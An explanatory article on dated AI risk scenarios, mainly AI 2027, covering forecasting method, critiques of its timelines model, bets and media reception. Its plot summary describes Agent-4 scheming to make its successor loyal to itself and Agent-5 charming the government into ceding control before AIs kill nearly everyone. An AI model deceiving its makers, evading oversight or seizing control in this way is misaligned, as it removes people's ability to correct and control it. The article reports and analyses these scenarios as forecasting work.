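# Dated AI risk scenarios and how the public, critics and policymakers react to them

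## What a dated AI scenario is

A dated AI scenario is a story about how artificial intelligence (AI) might develop and change society, with months or years given for the events. The best known is *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), which runs from mid-2025 to about 2030 and has two endings. In one of them, AI systems kill nearly everybody. Forerunners appeared in 2021 and 2024, and later scenarios include a memo about an economic crisis in 2028, which the investment-research firm Citrini published in February 2026.

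Naming a year makes a warning easy to remember and check, but also easy to mock if the year passes uneventfully. Whether naming one is worth that risk depends partly on what the year was meant to represent, and scenario writers have often meant something narrower than readers assumed.

A few terms recur in these texts. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do most of the intellectual work that people do, though definitions vary. *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024) defines it as technology that can automate complex knowledge work at or above the human level. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at almost every intellectual task. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI ability caused by AI systems doing AI research, with each gain speeding up the next.

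### Scenario and forecast

A forecast states how probable an event is by a given time, such as a 50% chance of AGI by the end of 2030. A scenario describes one possible future step by step and need not come with a probability. Planners often use scenarios in sets, without trying to pick the most likely one. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) contains five futures, meant to help officials test assumptions and find policies that would work in all of them. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* recommends the same approach for existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparably final), on the grounds that neither AI expertise nor forecasting has produced reliable predictions in this field.

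*AI 2027* combines a scenario with a forecast. It tells a single story that forks near the end, but presents it as a best guess and gives predictive accuracy as the goal. It also describes the story as one of many possible futures. The AI Futures Project, the organisation behind it, later called it a "descriptive forecast" in *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*.

In a podcast interview, AXRP's *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Eli Lifland, one of the authors, gave several reasons for combining the two. Plenty of people said that AI might take over, but hardly anyone had worked through what that would look like. A concrete story gives other people something definite to disagree with. It also reaches a wide audience, because readers finish stories and find them more pressing than abstract arguments. Unlike the others, this last reason concerns persuasion rather than research, and a vivid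 detail can do a lot to hold readers' attention without helping anyone find out what they believe. Lifland thinks the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging, was probably a very large part of the project's success.

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, puts more weight on scenarios' value for research. In Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026), he recommended them as a complement to ordinary forecasting, because writing out every step can show that a future he had dismissed is coherent, or that one he had taken for granted has plot holes he can't fix. People who argue about "fast" or "slow" progress are also often picturing different things without knowing it, and they find this out quickly if each of them has to write the story down.

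### Modal year and median year

Once a story has a date and its authors call it a best guess, it matters which kind of best guess they mean. The modal year is the single year to which a forecaster gives the most probability. The median year is the year by which the forecaster thinks the event as likely as not to have happened. These can be years apart. Take a forecaster with the following (invented) views about when AGI will arrive:

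| Year of arrival | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5% | 5% |
| 2027 | 20% | 25% |
| 2028 | 16% | 41% |
| 2029 | 11% | 52% |
| Later or never (no single year above 20%) | 48% | 100% |

The mode is 2027, since no other year gets as much as 20%. The median is 2029, when the running total of probability passes 50%. This forecaster can honestly call 2027 the most likely year for AGI and still see a 75% chance that it won't have arrived by the end of that year.

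Forecasts of new technology are often lopsided in this way. AGI cannot arrive before today, but it could arrive decades later than expected or never, so much of the probability lies in a long tail of late dates.

The year in the title of *AI 2027* was a mode, meaning the single most likely year, and it was kept partly for convenience. Alexander explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had moved from 2027 to 2028 during the project, though 2027 was still his mode. Other members of the team had medians later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning roughly that things go faster in it than in about four-fifths of the futures the team considered. He also admitted that changing the date would have been annoying, and Lifland told AXRP that moving the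 story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work. In November 2025 the team added a note to the scenario's front page saying that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were somewhat later.

### The delays a story leaves out

Part of the gap between mode and median arises because scenario writers leave out events that are individually unlikely. A few weeks after *AI 2027* appeared, a writer called Yitzi published an alternative in which a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protest delay the intelligence explosion until the next decade. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism* replies that this could well happen. It supposes that a market crash, a war over Taiwan and public unrest each have a 30% chance. Each is left out of the story because it is less likely than not, even though at least one of them will probably occur.

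If the three are independent, the chance that none happens is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, so the chance of at least one is about 66%. The uninterrupted future is still the most probable single path. A crash with no war and no unrest has a probability of about 15%, and Yitzi's future with all three has a probability of under 3%. An author who picks the most likely path will therefore write about an uninterrupted future, while expecting reality to have more disruptions and probably move more slowly.

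The result depends heavily on whether the shocks are independent, and a war over Taiwan would very likely crash the markets too. If the three shocks only ever came together, the chance of at least one would be 30%, and the claim that this is "more likely than not" would fail. But the list ends in "etc.", and five independent shocks at 30% each would leave only about a 17% chance of the smooth path. The numbers were an illustration, and the argument requires only that there are several possible delays that don't always occur together.

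Lifland described a related problem to AXRP. If a wild event has a 3% chance of happening each month, an author who always writes down the most likely outcome will never include it. Yet the chance of it happening at least once in three years is about 67%, if the months are independent. He thought the team had probably included too few wild events, though including more would have made the scenario easier to criticize.

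### The conjunction rule

Critics of long, detailed stories have a piece of elementary probability on their side. Under the conjunction rule, several events together can never be more probable than any one of them alone. The probability that A and B both happen is the probability of A multiplied by the probability of B given A, and since the second number is at most 1, the product cannot exceed the first. (Whether readers respect the rule in practice is a question for experiments.)

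A scenario quickly becomes less likely as it gains steps. If each of ten steps is 90% likely given that the earlier ones have happened, the probability that all ten occur is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. At 80% a step, it is about 11%. A scenario with hundreds of specific claims is, as a whole, almost certain to be false.

Kokotajlo acknowledged to Asterisk that a fully worked-out story is far less likely to be true than a few targeted claims. The authors argue that a story's main claim can still be probable when its details are not. Lifland said the team tried to write what it thought most likely on the big points, such as the timing, the role of governments and whether the AI systems end up with goals their makers did not intend. It then filled in details it knew were unlikely. He recalled, for example, that the team gave the AIs' specific goals in the story a probability of something like 10% or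 20%.

This reply is logically valid. If ten mutually exclusive stories each have a 6% chance of being true, and all of them end in superintelligence before 2035, then superintelligence before 2035 has a probability of at least 60%, even though each story is very probably false.

But the reply covers only details that the main claim doesn't need. In the ending where humanity dies, the AIs use a bioweapon, but Lifland thinks humanity would have died some other way without it, because people had already handed control to AIs that did not share their goals. By contrast, if automated programming doesn't lead to much faster AI research, the story has no intelligence explosion in 2027 and no obvious substitute for it. If a claim needs all ten steps and could not come true any other way, the claim itself has a 35% chance. So a critic who points to an unlikely detail needs to show that the conclusion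 depends on it, and a defender who says "that's just a detail" needs to explain how the conclusion could come true without it.

### "What 2026 Looks Like"

Kokotajlo had already tried the method in August 2021, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT, when he wrote *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021), a history of the next five years, for a workshop on such vignettes. He wrote an account of 2022, then an account of 2023 that took the first as given, and continued this way to 2026. He observed that most stories are written backwards from an ending the author already has in mind, and he wanted to avoid that. He expected the real world to diverge quickly from his account, and he invited anyone who wanted to hold this against his judgment to produce an equally detailed story from 2021 that had done better.

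A good deal of it came true. He described a boom in chatbots, training runs costing over $100 million, and a fight between the United States and China over chip exports. He also described AI systems writing notes to themselves before answering, a technique now called chain of thought, and developers getting better results by letting models run longer instead of making them bigger. He put the arrival of useful AI assistants in 2026, which he and his interviewer at Asterisk both counted as correct.

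Kokotajlo predicted American export controls for 2024, but they came in late 2022. He expected an AI to compete well with people at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, which also happened in 2022. He expected the chip shortage to ease in 2024 as new factories opened, but it got worse. He thought companies would build assistants by training language models on games, but they used problems in mathematics, coding and web research. His biggest error was predicting that AI-driven propaganda and censorship would split the internet into ideological territories with separate software, including one built by Mormons. He now says he was probably just wrong about this, though he remains unsure how much covert influence there has been.

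In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), Jonny Spicer picked out 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024 and judged 19 fully right, 9 partly right or ambiguous, and 7 wrong. The share he judged fully right fell from 7 of 9 for 2022 to 5 of 10 for 2023 and 7 of 16 for 2024. His impression was that the technical claims had held up better than the social ones. The grading was rough, since he spent about an hour on it, relied mostly on intuition, and counted vague statements such as "the hype is building" as predictions. He also changed several scores after showing them to Lifland, who was by then working with Kokotajlo.

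Even so, the result is impressive for 2021. It is less clear how much confidence it should give us in *AI 2027*. People still read the earlier essay partly because it turned out well, and one accurate scenario is weak evidence for a method. The essay also stops just before the extraordinary part. Kokotajlo later disclosed that his unfinished draft for 2027 had AI taking over that year, although his median for AGI was then about 2029. The predictions that Spicer graded are about products, spending and politics in a recognisable world. Kokotajlo told Asterisk that *AI 2027* covers more technological transitions than the earlier essay, and that it should generally be expected to be harder to get right.

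### "Situational Awareness"

The other forerunner, Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024), made 2027 a talking point. Published that June, it argued over 165 pages that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". Aschenbrenner had worked on the OpenAI team that studied how to control AI smarter than people, until the company fired him in April 2024. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, he says he was fired because he had shown outside experts a safety document, which OpenAI treated as a leak.

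He extrapolated from the four years between GPT-2 and GPT-4, when, he wrote, OpenAI's language models went from the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-school student. Computing power for training was growing a little more than threefold a year, and more efficient algorithms were contributing a similar gain. Multiplied together, these make a tenfold increase each year, or ten-thousandfold over four years. He also counted gains from turning chatbots into agents that can act on their own. He argued that another four years should bring a jump of the same size, from a smart high-school student to a system that can do the work of an AI researcher. Hundreds of millions of copies of such a system could compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. He expected the American government to have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

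Aschenbrenner's essay has dates and a sequence of events, but it argues from trends rather than narrating month by month. It calls AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" but gives no probability. Plausible things often fail to happen, so he will not strictly have been wrong if 2027 ends without AGI. Giving the most likely year and its probability would have told readers more.

Early responses to the essay were attentive but wary. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) called it a useful synthesis of conversations at the top of Silicon Valley, but warned that Aschenbrenner had just founded an AI investment firm and that most experts did not expect AGI to develop from the language models of the time. In August, Kannegieter objected that the case for imminent AGI rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. In September, Aschenbrenner spoke with the economist Erik Brynjolfsson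 at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's seminar *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024).

*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rated eight of Aschenbrenner's predictions. It judged three to be on track: the growth of computing and algorithms, the surge in investment, and models outpacing college graduates at knowledge work. AGI by 2027 and the government project were still open, and two later predictions were too early to grade. It marked one prediction wrong, that freely downloadable models would fade and leave American companies with a lasting lead. The scorecard, which was drafted with substantial help from an AI model, put the best of those models three to six months behind the leaders. A commenter replied that they were much further behind, and that investors plainly believed in the lead. An AI model also did most of the analysis in an earlier assessment, Harris's *How did Leopold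 do* (2026). Its readers disagreed about whether the arms race with China that Aschenbrenner had predicted was happening. One saw no sign of it. Another thought that Chinese companies had become far more competitive since 2024, but found little evidence of a national push for AGI behind them.

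## AI 2027 and its expert critics

*AI 2027* came out on 3 April 2025, ten months after Aschenbrenner's essay. Its critics mostly challenged the calculations published with it rather than its plot.

### The plot

AI 2027 centres on OpenBrain, a company that Kokotajlo and colleagues invented to avoid singling out a real one. Its competitors are three to nine months behind. In mid-2025, AI agents can order a burrito or write code, but they bungle enough tasks that few people rely on them. OpenBrain then builds the world's biggest datacentres and trains a series of models, each of which helps its engineers build the next. Agent-1 takes about 200 times as much computing to train as GPT-4 did. Agent-2 arrives in January 2027. By then China has pooled its AI work in one national effort, and in February its spies steal Agent-2.

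In March 2027, Agent-3 becomes the first superhuman coder, able to take over all of OpenBrain's programming. By September the company has Agent-4, which is better than any person at AI research and does not share its makers' goals. Agent-4 plans to make its successor loyal to itself. OpenBrain's researchers find evidence of this, someone leaks it to the press, and a committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4 while China is only months behind.

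In the "race" ending, the committee lets OpenBrain keep using Agent-4. Agent-4 designs Agent-5, which charms the government into giving it more and more control, and in 2030 the AIs kill nearly everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee locks the shared memory that copies of Agent-4 use to coordinate, shuts the system down and has OpenBrain build replacements whose reasoning people can read. The United States still gets superintelligence in 2028 and reaches a deal with China. People become very rich, but only a handful of them control the AI.

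The computer scientist Wei Dai asked why Agent-4, which would know how its makers might catch it, lets them lock the memory without resisting. Kokotajlo called this a good objection and said he had considered it before publication. He suggested that Agent-4 might be brilliant at research but poor at office politics, or that the committee might act before Agent-4 found out. He added that Dai could treat the point as a reason to doubt the hopeful slowdown ending, since Agent-4 does get its way through politics in the other branch.

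### How the team wrote it

The authors wrote the story one period at a time, as Kokotajlo had done in 2021. When they reached an ending, they threw the draft away and started again. They wrote the race ending first and say they weren't aiming for it. They added the other branch to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out the decisions of companies and governments, and on comments from more than 100 people. Research supplements covered computing power, timelines, the speed of the intelligence explosion, security and the AIs' goals.

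Kokotajlo and colleagues aimed for accuracy in AI 2027 and said the scenario was not a recommendation. They called the task impossible, comparing it to predicting how a third world war in 2027 would go, but thought it worth attempting for the same reason that the American military simulates wars over Taiwan.

### From 15 minutes to a superhuman coder

The timelines supplement, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), drew the most detailed criticism. It estimates when a leading company would have a superhuman coder, defined as a system that finishes coding tasks 30 times as fast as the best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 times as many copies of the system as it has human research engineers, using 5% of its computing power. The system need not be good at choosing which experiments to run.

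AI 2027's simpler method starts from a measurement by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on software tasks, gives the same tasks to AI systems, and works out each system's time horizon, which is the length of task at which it succeeds a given share of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model released in early 2025, had a horizon of 15 minutes at 80% reliability.

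METR had found that horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. From 2024 onward they doubled about every three and a half months, but that estimate was based on few data points. Lifland and Jurkovic settled on a doubling time of four and a half months.

Next they had to estimate the time horizon a superhuman coder would need, and their answers differed widely. Jurkovic thought it would be about six weeks of human work. Lifland's middle estimate was ten years, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years. He thought six months would be enough on real projects. But METR's tasks give clearer feedback than real projects, and the people it timed were often new to the code, so an AI might score very well on METR's tasks and still be unable to replace a company's engineers.

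Finally, the doublings might get faster. Going from two-month to four-month tasks may take less new skill than going from two-hour to four-hour ones, because long tasks all draw on the same abilities to plan and to notice mistakes. Lifland gave a 45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before, a 45% chance that the pace would stay constant, and a 10% chance that it would slow. Growth of the first kind is called superexponential. Using only the middle values, and starting in March 2025, the arithmetic comes out like this:

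| Horizon needed | Doublings from 15 minutes | Date with a constant doubling time | Date if each doubling is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic: about 250 working hours | 10 | December 2028 | August 2027 |
| Lifland: 20,000 working hours | 16.3 | April 2031 | April 2028 |

The shrinking doublings bring Lifland's date forward by three years.

In the full model, Lifland and Jurkovic also added about four months for making the system fast and cheap enough, and subtracted about one because companies have better models in-house than they have released. They assumed that AI would increasingly speed up its own development. Jurkovic estimated that by the time a superhuman coder existed, algorithms would be improving 5.5 times as fast as they would without AI help, while Lifland estimated 8.5 times. They then ran the calculation thousands of times, drawing most of the numbers from a range.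 Lifland's median was August 2027, with an 80% interval from October 2025 to 2039.

### Benchmarks and gaps

Lifland put more weight on a second method, which starts with RE-Bench, a set of automatically scored research-engineering problems. The forecasters fitted an S-shaped curve to past scores to predict when an AI would do about as well on these problems as the best human could in eight hours, and got 2026. They then listed what such a system would still lack and estimated how many months each gap would take to close at the 2024 pace of progress.

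Lifland's middle estimates were 18 months for longer tasks, 3 for large bodies of code, 6 for working without automatic feedback, 1.4 for handling several projects at once, 1.7 for specialised knowledge, 6.9 for speed and cost, and 5.5 for anything he had missed. These add up to about 42 months, before any allowance for AI speeding up the work. Professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch gave estimates totalling about 75 months, including 18 for working without automatic feedback.

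With the speed-ups included, the median was December 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch. After considering politics, the economy and other factors outside the model, they gave overall medians of 2030, 2028 and 2033 respectively. All three overall medians are later than March 2027, when the superhuman coder arrives in the story.

The host of the YouTube channel AI Explained doubted that the gaps would close so quickly. He argued that some of the knowledge that makes specialists good is private, and that its owners would guard it more closely once they saw what it was worth. He also thought that 80% reliability would be shockingly low for a system acting on its own in areas such as cyberwarfare. When Lifland pointed him to the supplement's list of gaps, the host replied that he had read it and that it ignored two of his four main concerns. Lifland's version of the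 model allows 5.5 months for unknown gaps, which would have to cover problems like these, though Lifland thought they could plausibly take as long as 30 months. It is honest to include such an allowance, but nobody has much evidence about how long it should be.

### The sloth with an abacus

Peter Johnson, who posted on Reddit as Mambo-12345, noticed something odd about the first method. If every doubling takes a tenth less time than the last, infinitely many of them fit into a finite period. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the total is

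4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 45 months.

In this branch of the model, the horizon becomes infinite in December 2028, regardless of its starting length or the length a superhuman coder needs. Johnson objected that even "a sloth with an abacus" would reach AGI within a few years. If the best AI of March 2025 had managed tasks of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, it would have been 60 billion times worse by this measure, but on Lifland's middle values it would have reached his ten-year threshold only about eight months later.

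Kokotajlo and colleagues admitted that their "quick-and-dirty" method for this part did not work for arbitrary starting points. They defended the curve for systems that existed, on the grounds that the argument about general planning skills does not apply to a sloth. They later said that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, so that the doubling time matches the system's ability. Under that rule, the 15-nanosecond system would need about 160 years to reach 15 minutes.

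That answers the objection about the sloth, but it does not show that the real systems of March 2025 were 45 months from an infinite horizon. That figure depends entirely on the assumptions that the first doubling takes 4.5 months and that each doubling is 10% shorter than the last. If each were 5% shorter instead, the horizon would become infinite in September 2032.

### titotal's critique

In June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the same model. Earlier critics had said that it relied too much on straight lines, and the AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* had answered that a nice straight line was at least a great place to start. titotal's complaint was closer to the opposite, that the team had bent the line upward without a good reason.

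In late 2025 the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* admitted that the original argument for faster-than-exponential growth in AI time horizons was underdeveloped, and offered a better one. An AI that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon, because there is no length at which it starts to fail. It can reach that horizon in a finite amount of progress only if growth at some point becomes faster than exponential. METR's researchers had made the same argument.

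But this concerns where the curve ends up. Horizons could double at a steady rate for years, with the curve bending only near the end, which the team thinks is conceivable but unlikely. To judge when the bend begins, Lifland relied on his own experience of programming. He compared going from one-hour to four-hour tasks with going from one-week to four-week tasks, and his estimates implied that each doubling gets about 7% easier over that range, and 30% easier between weeks and years. He concluded that the model's curve was too aggressive for short tasks and that the team should have given superexponential growth a probability above 45%. Others have different intuitions. In *The practical value of flawed models*, a blogger who had tried out the code recalled setting that probability to about zero.

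titotal also ran the model backwards, to see whether it reproduced the past. It did not. For earlier years it implied that AI tools had been slowing research down, which made no sense given how the team defined the speed-up. The cause turned out to be a bug. Lifland had meant to interpolate the extra speed that AI provides, so that halfway between a multiplier of 1.1 and one of 8.5 research would run 1.87 times as fast as without AI. The code interpolated the whole multiplier and got 3.06. Correcting this alone moved the median about nine months later. It also made the superexponential curve fit past horizons much better, but the team put that largely down to luck, since it had not run the test before publishing.

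The website also had a problem with a graph, which showed horizons rising toward the superhuman coder on a curve that readers could easily take for the model's output. Lifland had drawn a simplified curve, with each doubling 15% easier than the last. He had meant to replace it with a real run of the model but ran out of time. (The team later found a bug in the simplified curve.) Alexander and Kokotajlo then posted new METR results beside the curve and called them consistent with the forecast, though Kokotajlo said it was far too early to tell. The team apologised. It pointed out that the drawn curve rose faster in 2025 than a typical run of the model did, so a proper comparison would have made the new results look better for the forecast. That is a fair point, and it suggests that the mistake came more from haste than from a wish to sell the forecast.

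The AI 2027 team largely accepted some of titotal's criticisms. titotal drew several curves that fit the same few data points but led to very different futures, and the team said this section would have suited its own blog. The team also accepted that the parts of the benchmarks-and-gaps method fitted together badly. For instance, the write-up did not make clear that the forecasters had replaced the 2026 date from the RE-Bench curve with their own judgments. The team also withdrew one argument for superexponential growth.

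Lifland began revising the model before titotal's post appeared, mostly in response to Johnson. His biggest change was to account better for diminishing returns, meaning that each further advance takes more research than the last. In May 2025 his median moved from August 2027 to February 2029 on the first method, and from December 2028 to March 2030 on the second. The team later calculated that all the corrections to the first method together moved its median to November 2029 and lowered the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. The team paid Johnson and titotal $500 each, and replaced the whole model at the end of 2025.

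The AI Futures Project calls revisions of this size normal in a young field, and mentions another well-known model in which fixing an error would bring the date about ten years closer. Still, the median wait, counted from April 2025, nearly doubled from 28 months to 55. The team is right that a 30% chance of such a system by the end of 2027 would be reason enough to prepare. But if outside readers can move a forecast by two years within months of its release, nobody should have relied on the original date. Zvi pointed out in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* that the process itself worked well, since the team put a wrong answer on the internet, got a careful critique and improved the model.

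### Bottlenecks

Steve Newman, a software entrepreneur, questioned AI 2027's account of what happens after the superhuman coder arrives. In its supplement on the intelligence explosion, AI 2027 estimated that going from the superhuman coder to full superintelligence would take about a hundred years of research at the ordinary human pace, but about a year with AIs doing the research. That requires a speed-up of as much as 250 times.

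Newman called this a bet against Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If a fraction of a job can't be sped up, the maximum speedup for the whole job is one divided by that fraction. If 1% of the work stays at its old pace, the whole job can get at most 100 times faster, even if the other 99% takes no time at all. For a speedup of 250 times, no more than 0.4% of the work can stay at its old pace. AI research includes many activities, and Newman thought it very likely that at least one of them would slow down the rest.

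The authors endorsed a reply by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who asked Newman to imagine the same situation in pure mathematics, with a billion copies of each of the thousand best mathematicians running at a thousand times human speed. Greenblatt would expect mathematics to advance more than a thousand times faster. Mathematics also involves many kinds of work, but the copies could do all of them. By the later stages of the scenario, the AIs are better than the best human researchers at everything, so no task has to wait for a person.

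This is a good answer if the bottleneck is human labour, but AI researchers, unlike mathematicians, need to run experiments on expensive chips. Greenblatt acknowledged that limits on computing power could be very important, and said Newman should have argued from them directly. He guessed that better judgment about which experiments to run could get more than 100 times as much out of the same chips. He reasoned that the best employee of an AI company probably uses computing power about ten times as well as the median one. An AI that beat the best employee by twice that gap (ten times ten) would use it 100 times as well as that employee. Nobody has observed anything beyond the human range, but Greenblatt thought the extrapolation reasonable because he saw no sign of a slowdown within that range. He also accepted that Newman's argument has some force at the superhuman-coder stage, when people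 still do part of the work. The dispute depends on how far good judgment can replace chips, and neither of them had measurements that would settle it.

### Rivals, China and money

Max Harms, another AI safety researcher, mostly liked the scenario but thought its politics too tidy. He expected several American companies to race close together, whereas the story has one clear leader. He didn't think China would clearly fall behind, or need to "wake up" to the race. He also expected companies to release models as good as Agent-3 instead of keeping them for internal use. He doubted that the Trump administration's AI policy would be as sane and predictable as in the story.

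Kokotajlo and colleagues replied that most industries have a technological leader, even if it is only a few months ahead. In an intelligence explosion, those months would matter a lot. If research runs ten times faster than usual, a company three months ahead has made two and a half years of ordinary progress that its rival hasn't. This argument holds if the explosion is that fast and the rival can't copy or steal the results, but in AI 2027 China does steal a model. They promised a separate post on China, since many other readers shared the doubt. They cited the administration's recent move to stop China buying Nvidia's H20 chips as evidence that it sometimes listened to good advice about AI.

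The policy writer Anton Leicht questioned how secret AI development would be funded, arguing that investors and governments would need to see AI succeeding in ordinary use before they paid for ever larger datacentres. The authors thought private demonstrations would keep investors happy for the year the scenario's intelligence explosion would take, and mentioned Safe Superintelligence, a company valued at $30 billion without having made a product. The analyst Azeem Azhar calculated that Trump's tariffs could raise the cost of an advanced datacentre by 15 to 17% or more. The authors didn't dispute the figure, but the computing power of the largest AI systems was growing about fourfold a year, and at that rate a 17% setback would mean a delay of about six weeks. They allowed for a delay of a few months, and took the risk of a full recession more seriously.

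### The charge of false rigor

Some critics objected less to particular numbers than to the impression they made. titotal suspected that the "secret sauce" behind the success of *AI 2027* was its combination of a gripping story and seemingly rigorous research. A casual reader would see graphs, simulations and five supplements, and assume that solid evidence supported the date. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing sceptic about large language models, called *AI 2027* a "work of fiction".

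That is hard to dispute as a description of the story, but its strength as a criticism depends on how much the supplements add. Much of the timelines model was judgment expressed in numbers, and no one could have read Lifland's interval of one month to 1,200 years off a graph. The AI Futures Project doesn't deny this, but it maintains that judgment combined with a model is better than judgment alone, and that writing down the numbers lets other people see where the date comes from. Johnson and titotal were able to find the faults they did because the team had published its code.

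The team also denied overclaiming. The front page said that trends, wargames and expert feedback had "informed" a best guess, and two notes later in the story said that the team's uncertainty was growing. The timelines supplement gave results from different forecasters whose medians were years apart. But the supplement had no comparable warning until December 2025, eight months after the scenario came out, when the team added a note that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment". So titotal's criticism had some merit, even if nobody meant to mislead.

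titotal drew a practical conclusion as well: people shouldn't base life decisions on models with so little support, and should make plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty. Lifland answered that nobody can avoid guessing. Someone deciding whether to start law school is betting on the next few decades, and ignoring AGI amounts to assuming that it is far off. He agreed about robust plans, but thought they should also hold up if AGI comes soon. It is possible to accept all of that without the model, simply by granting that 2027 couldn't be ruled out.

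The authors also defended AI 2027 by arguing that concrete claims can be checked. They wrote that "sticking our necks out" would make it possible to see, years later, who had been right. AI 2027 predicts, for example, that only 4% of Americans will name AI when Gallup asks in 2027 about the country's most important problem. The authors supported this figure by noting that climate change had recently got 1%.

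The headline date is a less informative test of AI 2027 than the smaller predictions along the way. If 2027 ends without a superhuman coder, the authors can say that their corrected model gave that outcome a 70% chance. An intelligence explosion in 2027 would be strong evidence for their forecast, but its absence would be only weak evidence against it.

### Rival scenarios and bets

Kokotajlo and colleagues invited critics to write their own scenarios, and planned to give thousands of dollars in prizes for the best. Yitzi's story of a crash, a war and mass protest was an early response. titotal also wrote one, called "Slopworld". The AI Futures Project recommended it as a guide to what titotal expects, while noting that titotal specifically says it isn't a forecast. This makes the contest uneven, because only the side that made a forecast can turn out to be wrong.

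Bets avoid that problem. Within a few weeks of publication the team had confirmed two:

| Opponent | What the authors need | Stakes | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diego Basch | A superhuman coder by the end of 2028 | $100 each way | Guillermo Rauch |
| Jan Kulveit | *AI 2027* at least as accurate as *What 2026 looks like*, as of April 2028 | Authors win $800 or lose $100 | Some of Zvi Mowshowitz, Philip Tetlock, Daniel Eth and the top three AIs of the day |

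The first bet is at even stakes, so it is worth taking only for someone who thinks a superhuman coder is at least as likely as not to arrive by the end of 2028. That made it about fair for Kokotajlo, whose median was 2028, but a bad bet for Lifland, whose median was 2030. The authors come out ahead on average in the second bet if the new scenario has better than a one-in-nine chance of matching the old one. The post announcing the bets still called those odds "criminal" and predicted that Kulveit would win.

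The team wanted more bets, but most offers depended mainly on whether an intelligence explosion would happen in 2027 or 2028, and it saw little point in betting on that repeatedly. It asked instead for conditional bets on what would follow if one did.

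## AI 2027 in the press, on video and in politics

Most of AI 2027's audience probably never opened the document its critics were arguing over. Kokotajlo and colleagues counted almost a million visitors to the website within a few weeks of the scenario's release, including everyone who glanced at the first screen and left. By the end of 2025, one YouTube video about the scenario had close to nine million views, and the American vice president had told an interviewer that he had read AI 2027, which gave other people a reason to mention it.

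### Podcasts and talks

The authors did much of the early publicity themselves. Kokotajlo and Alexander's interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel got 166,000 views in those first weeks. Kokotajlo also went on *Hard Fork*, a New York Times technology podcast, and on the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck's show. Team members gave talks at Harvard, OpenAI and the Federation of American Scientists.

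Others then retold AI 2027 to their own audiences. One YouTuber went through it page by page, declined to give an opinion and asked viewers for theirs, which drew 575 comments. The host of the podcast *Doom Debates* called it "quite a masterpiece" but thought the authors had not gone far enough.

Commentators sometimes focused on parts of the story that Kokotajlo and colleagues considered inessential. On their podcast *Risky Business*, Nate Silver and Maria Konnikova argued about whether an AI could manipulate people. Silver pointed out that good poker players don't let opponents manipulate them. Konnikova, who has also played professionally, replied that this is easy at a poker table, where everyone knows the others are trying to deceive them, but that elsewhere people have to stay open to honest cooperation. Kokotajlo and colleagues answered that their overall forecast would not change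 if AI turned out to be bad at manipulation. They may be right about the timing, but Silver's doubt applies to an important part of the race ending, in which Agent-5 gets control of the government largely by charming it.

### The 80,000 Hours video

The non-profit 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to work on major global problems, released a video about AI 2027 in July 2025. It was the first long video on a new channel, and the team expected 15,000 to 50,000 views. It had 8.9 million by late December, and 80,000 Hours later put the total above 10 million.

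The video took about nine weeks to make. It cost about $50,000 directly, or about $160,000 once the team counted some 450 hours of staff time. People watched it for 1.4 million hours, so at the higher figure each hour of viewing cost about 11 cents.

The makers list many likely reasons for the video's success, including a producer from the film world, a likeable presenter who had once been an actor, a strong opening and an emotional ending. They also tested titles and thumbnails against each other for weeks, which they called crucial. An announcement to the organisation's 500,000 newsletter subscribers helped at the start. But the share of people who clicked on the video rose over time, which the team took as a sign that the new people YouTube showed it to liked it even more than the subscribers had.

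They also thought that the topic did well by default. The BBC World Service had an unusual success with its own video on the scenario, and a YouTuber called Mithuna made one that did 8.1 times as well as her average. The 80,000 Hours team's next video offers a rough comparison. It was about an episode in which Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler":

| | AI 2027 video | Grok video |
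|---|---|---|
| Cost, including staff time | about $160,000 | about $174,000 |
| Views by late December 2025 | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Hours watched | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| Average share of the video watched | 29% | 35% |
| Views arriving from outside YouTube | 4% | 1.1% |

The same people spent slightly more on the Grok video than on the AI 2027 video, but it got less than a third of the views, even though those who clicked on it watched more of it. The comparison is imperfect because the AI 2027 video had been out for three months longer and, as the new channel's first video, was more of a novelty. Still, three channels with different styles all did unusually well with AI 2027, so the scenario itself probably contributed.

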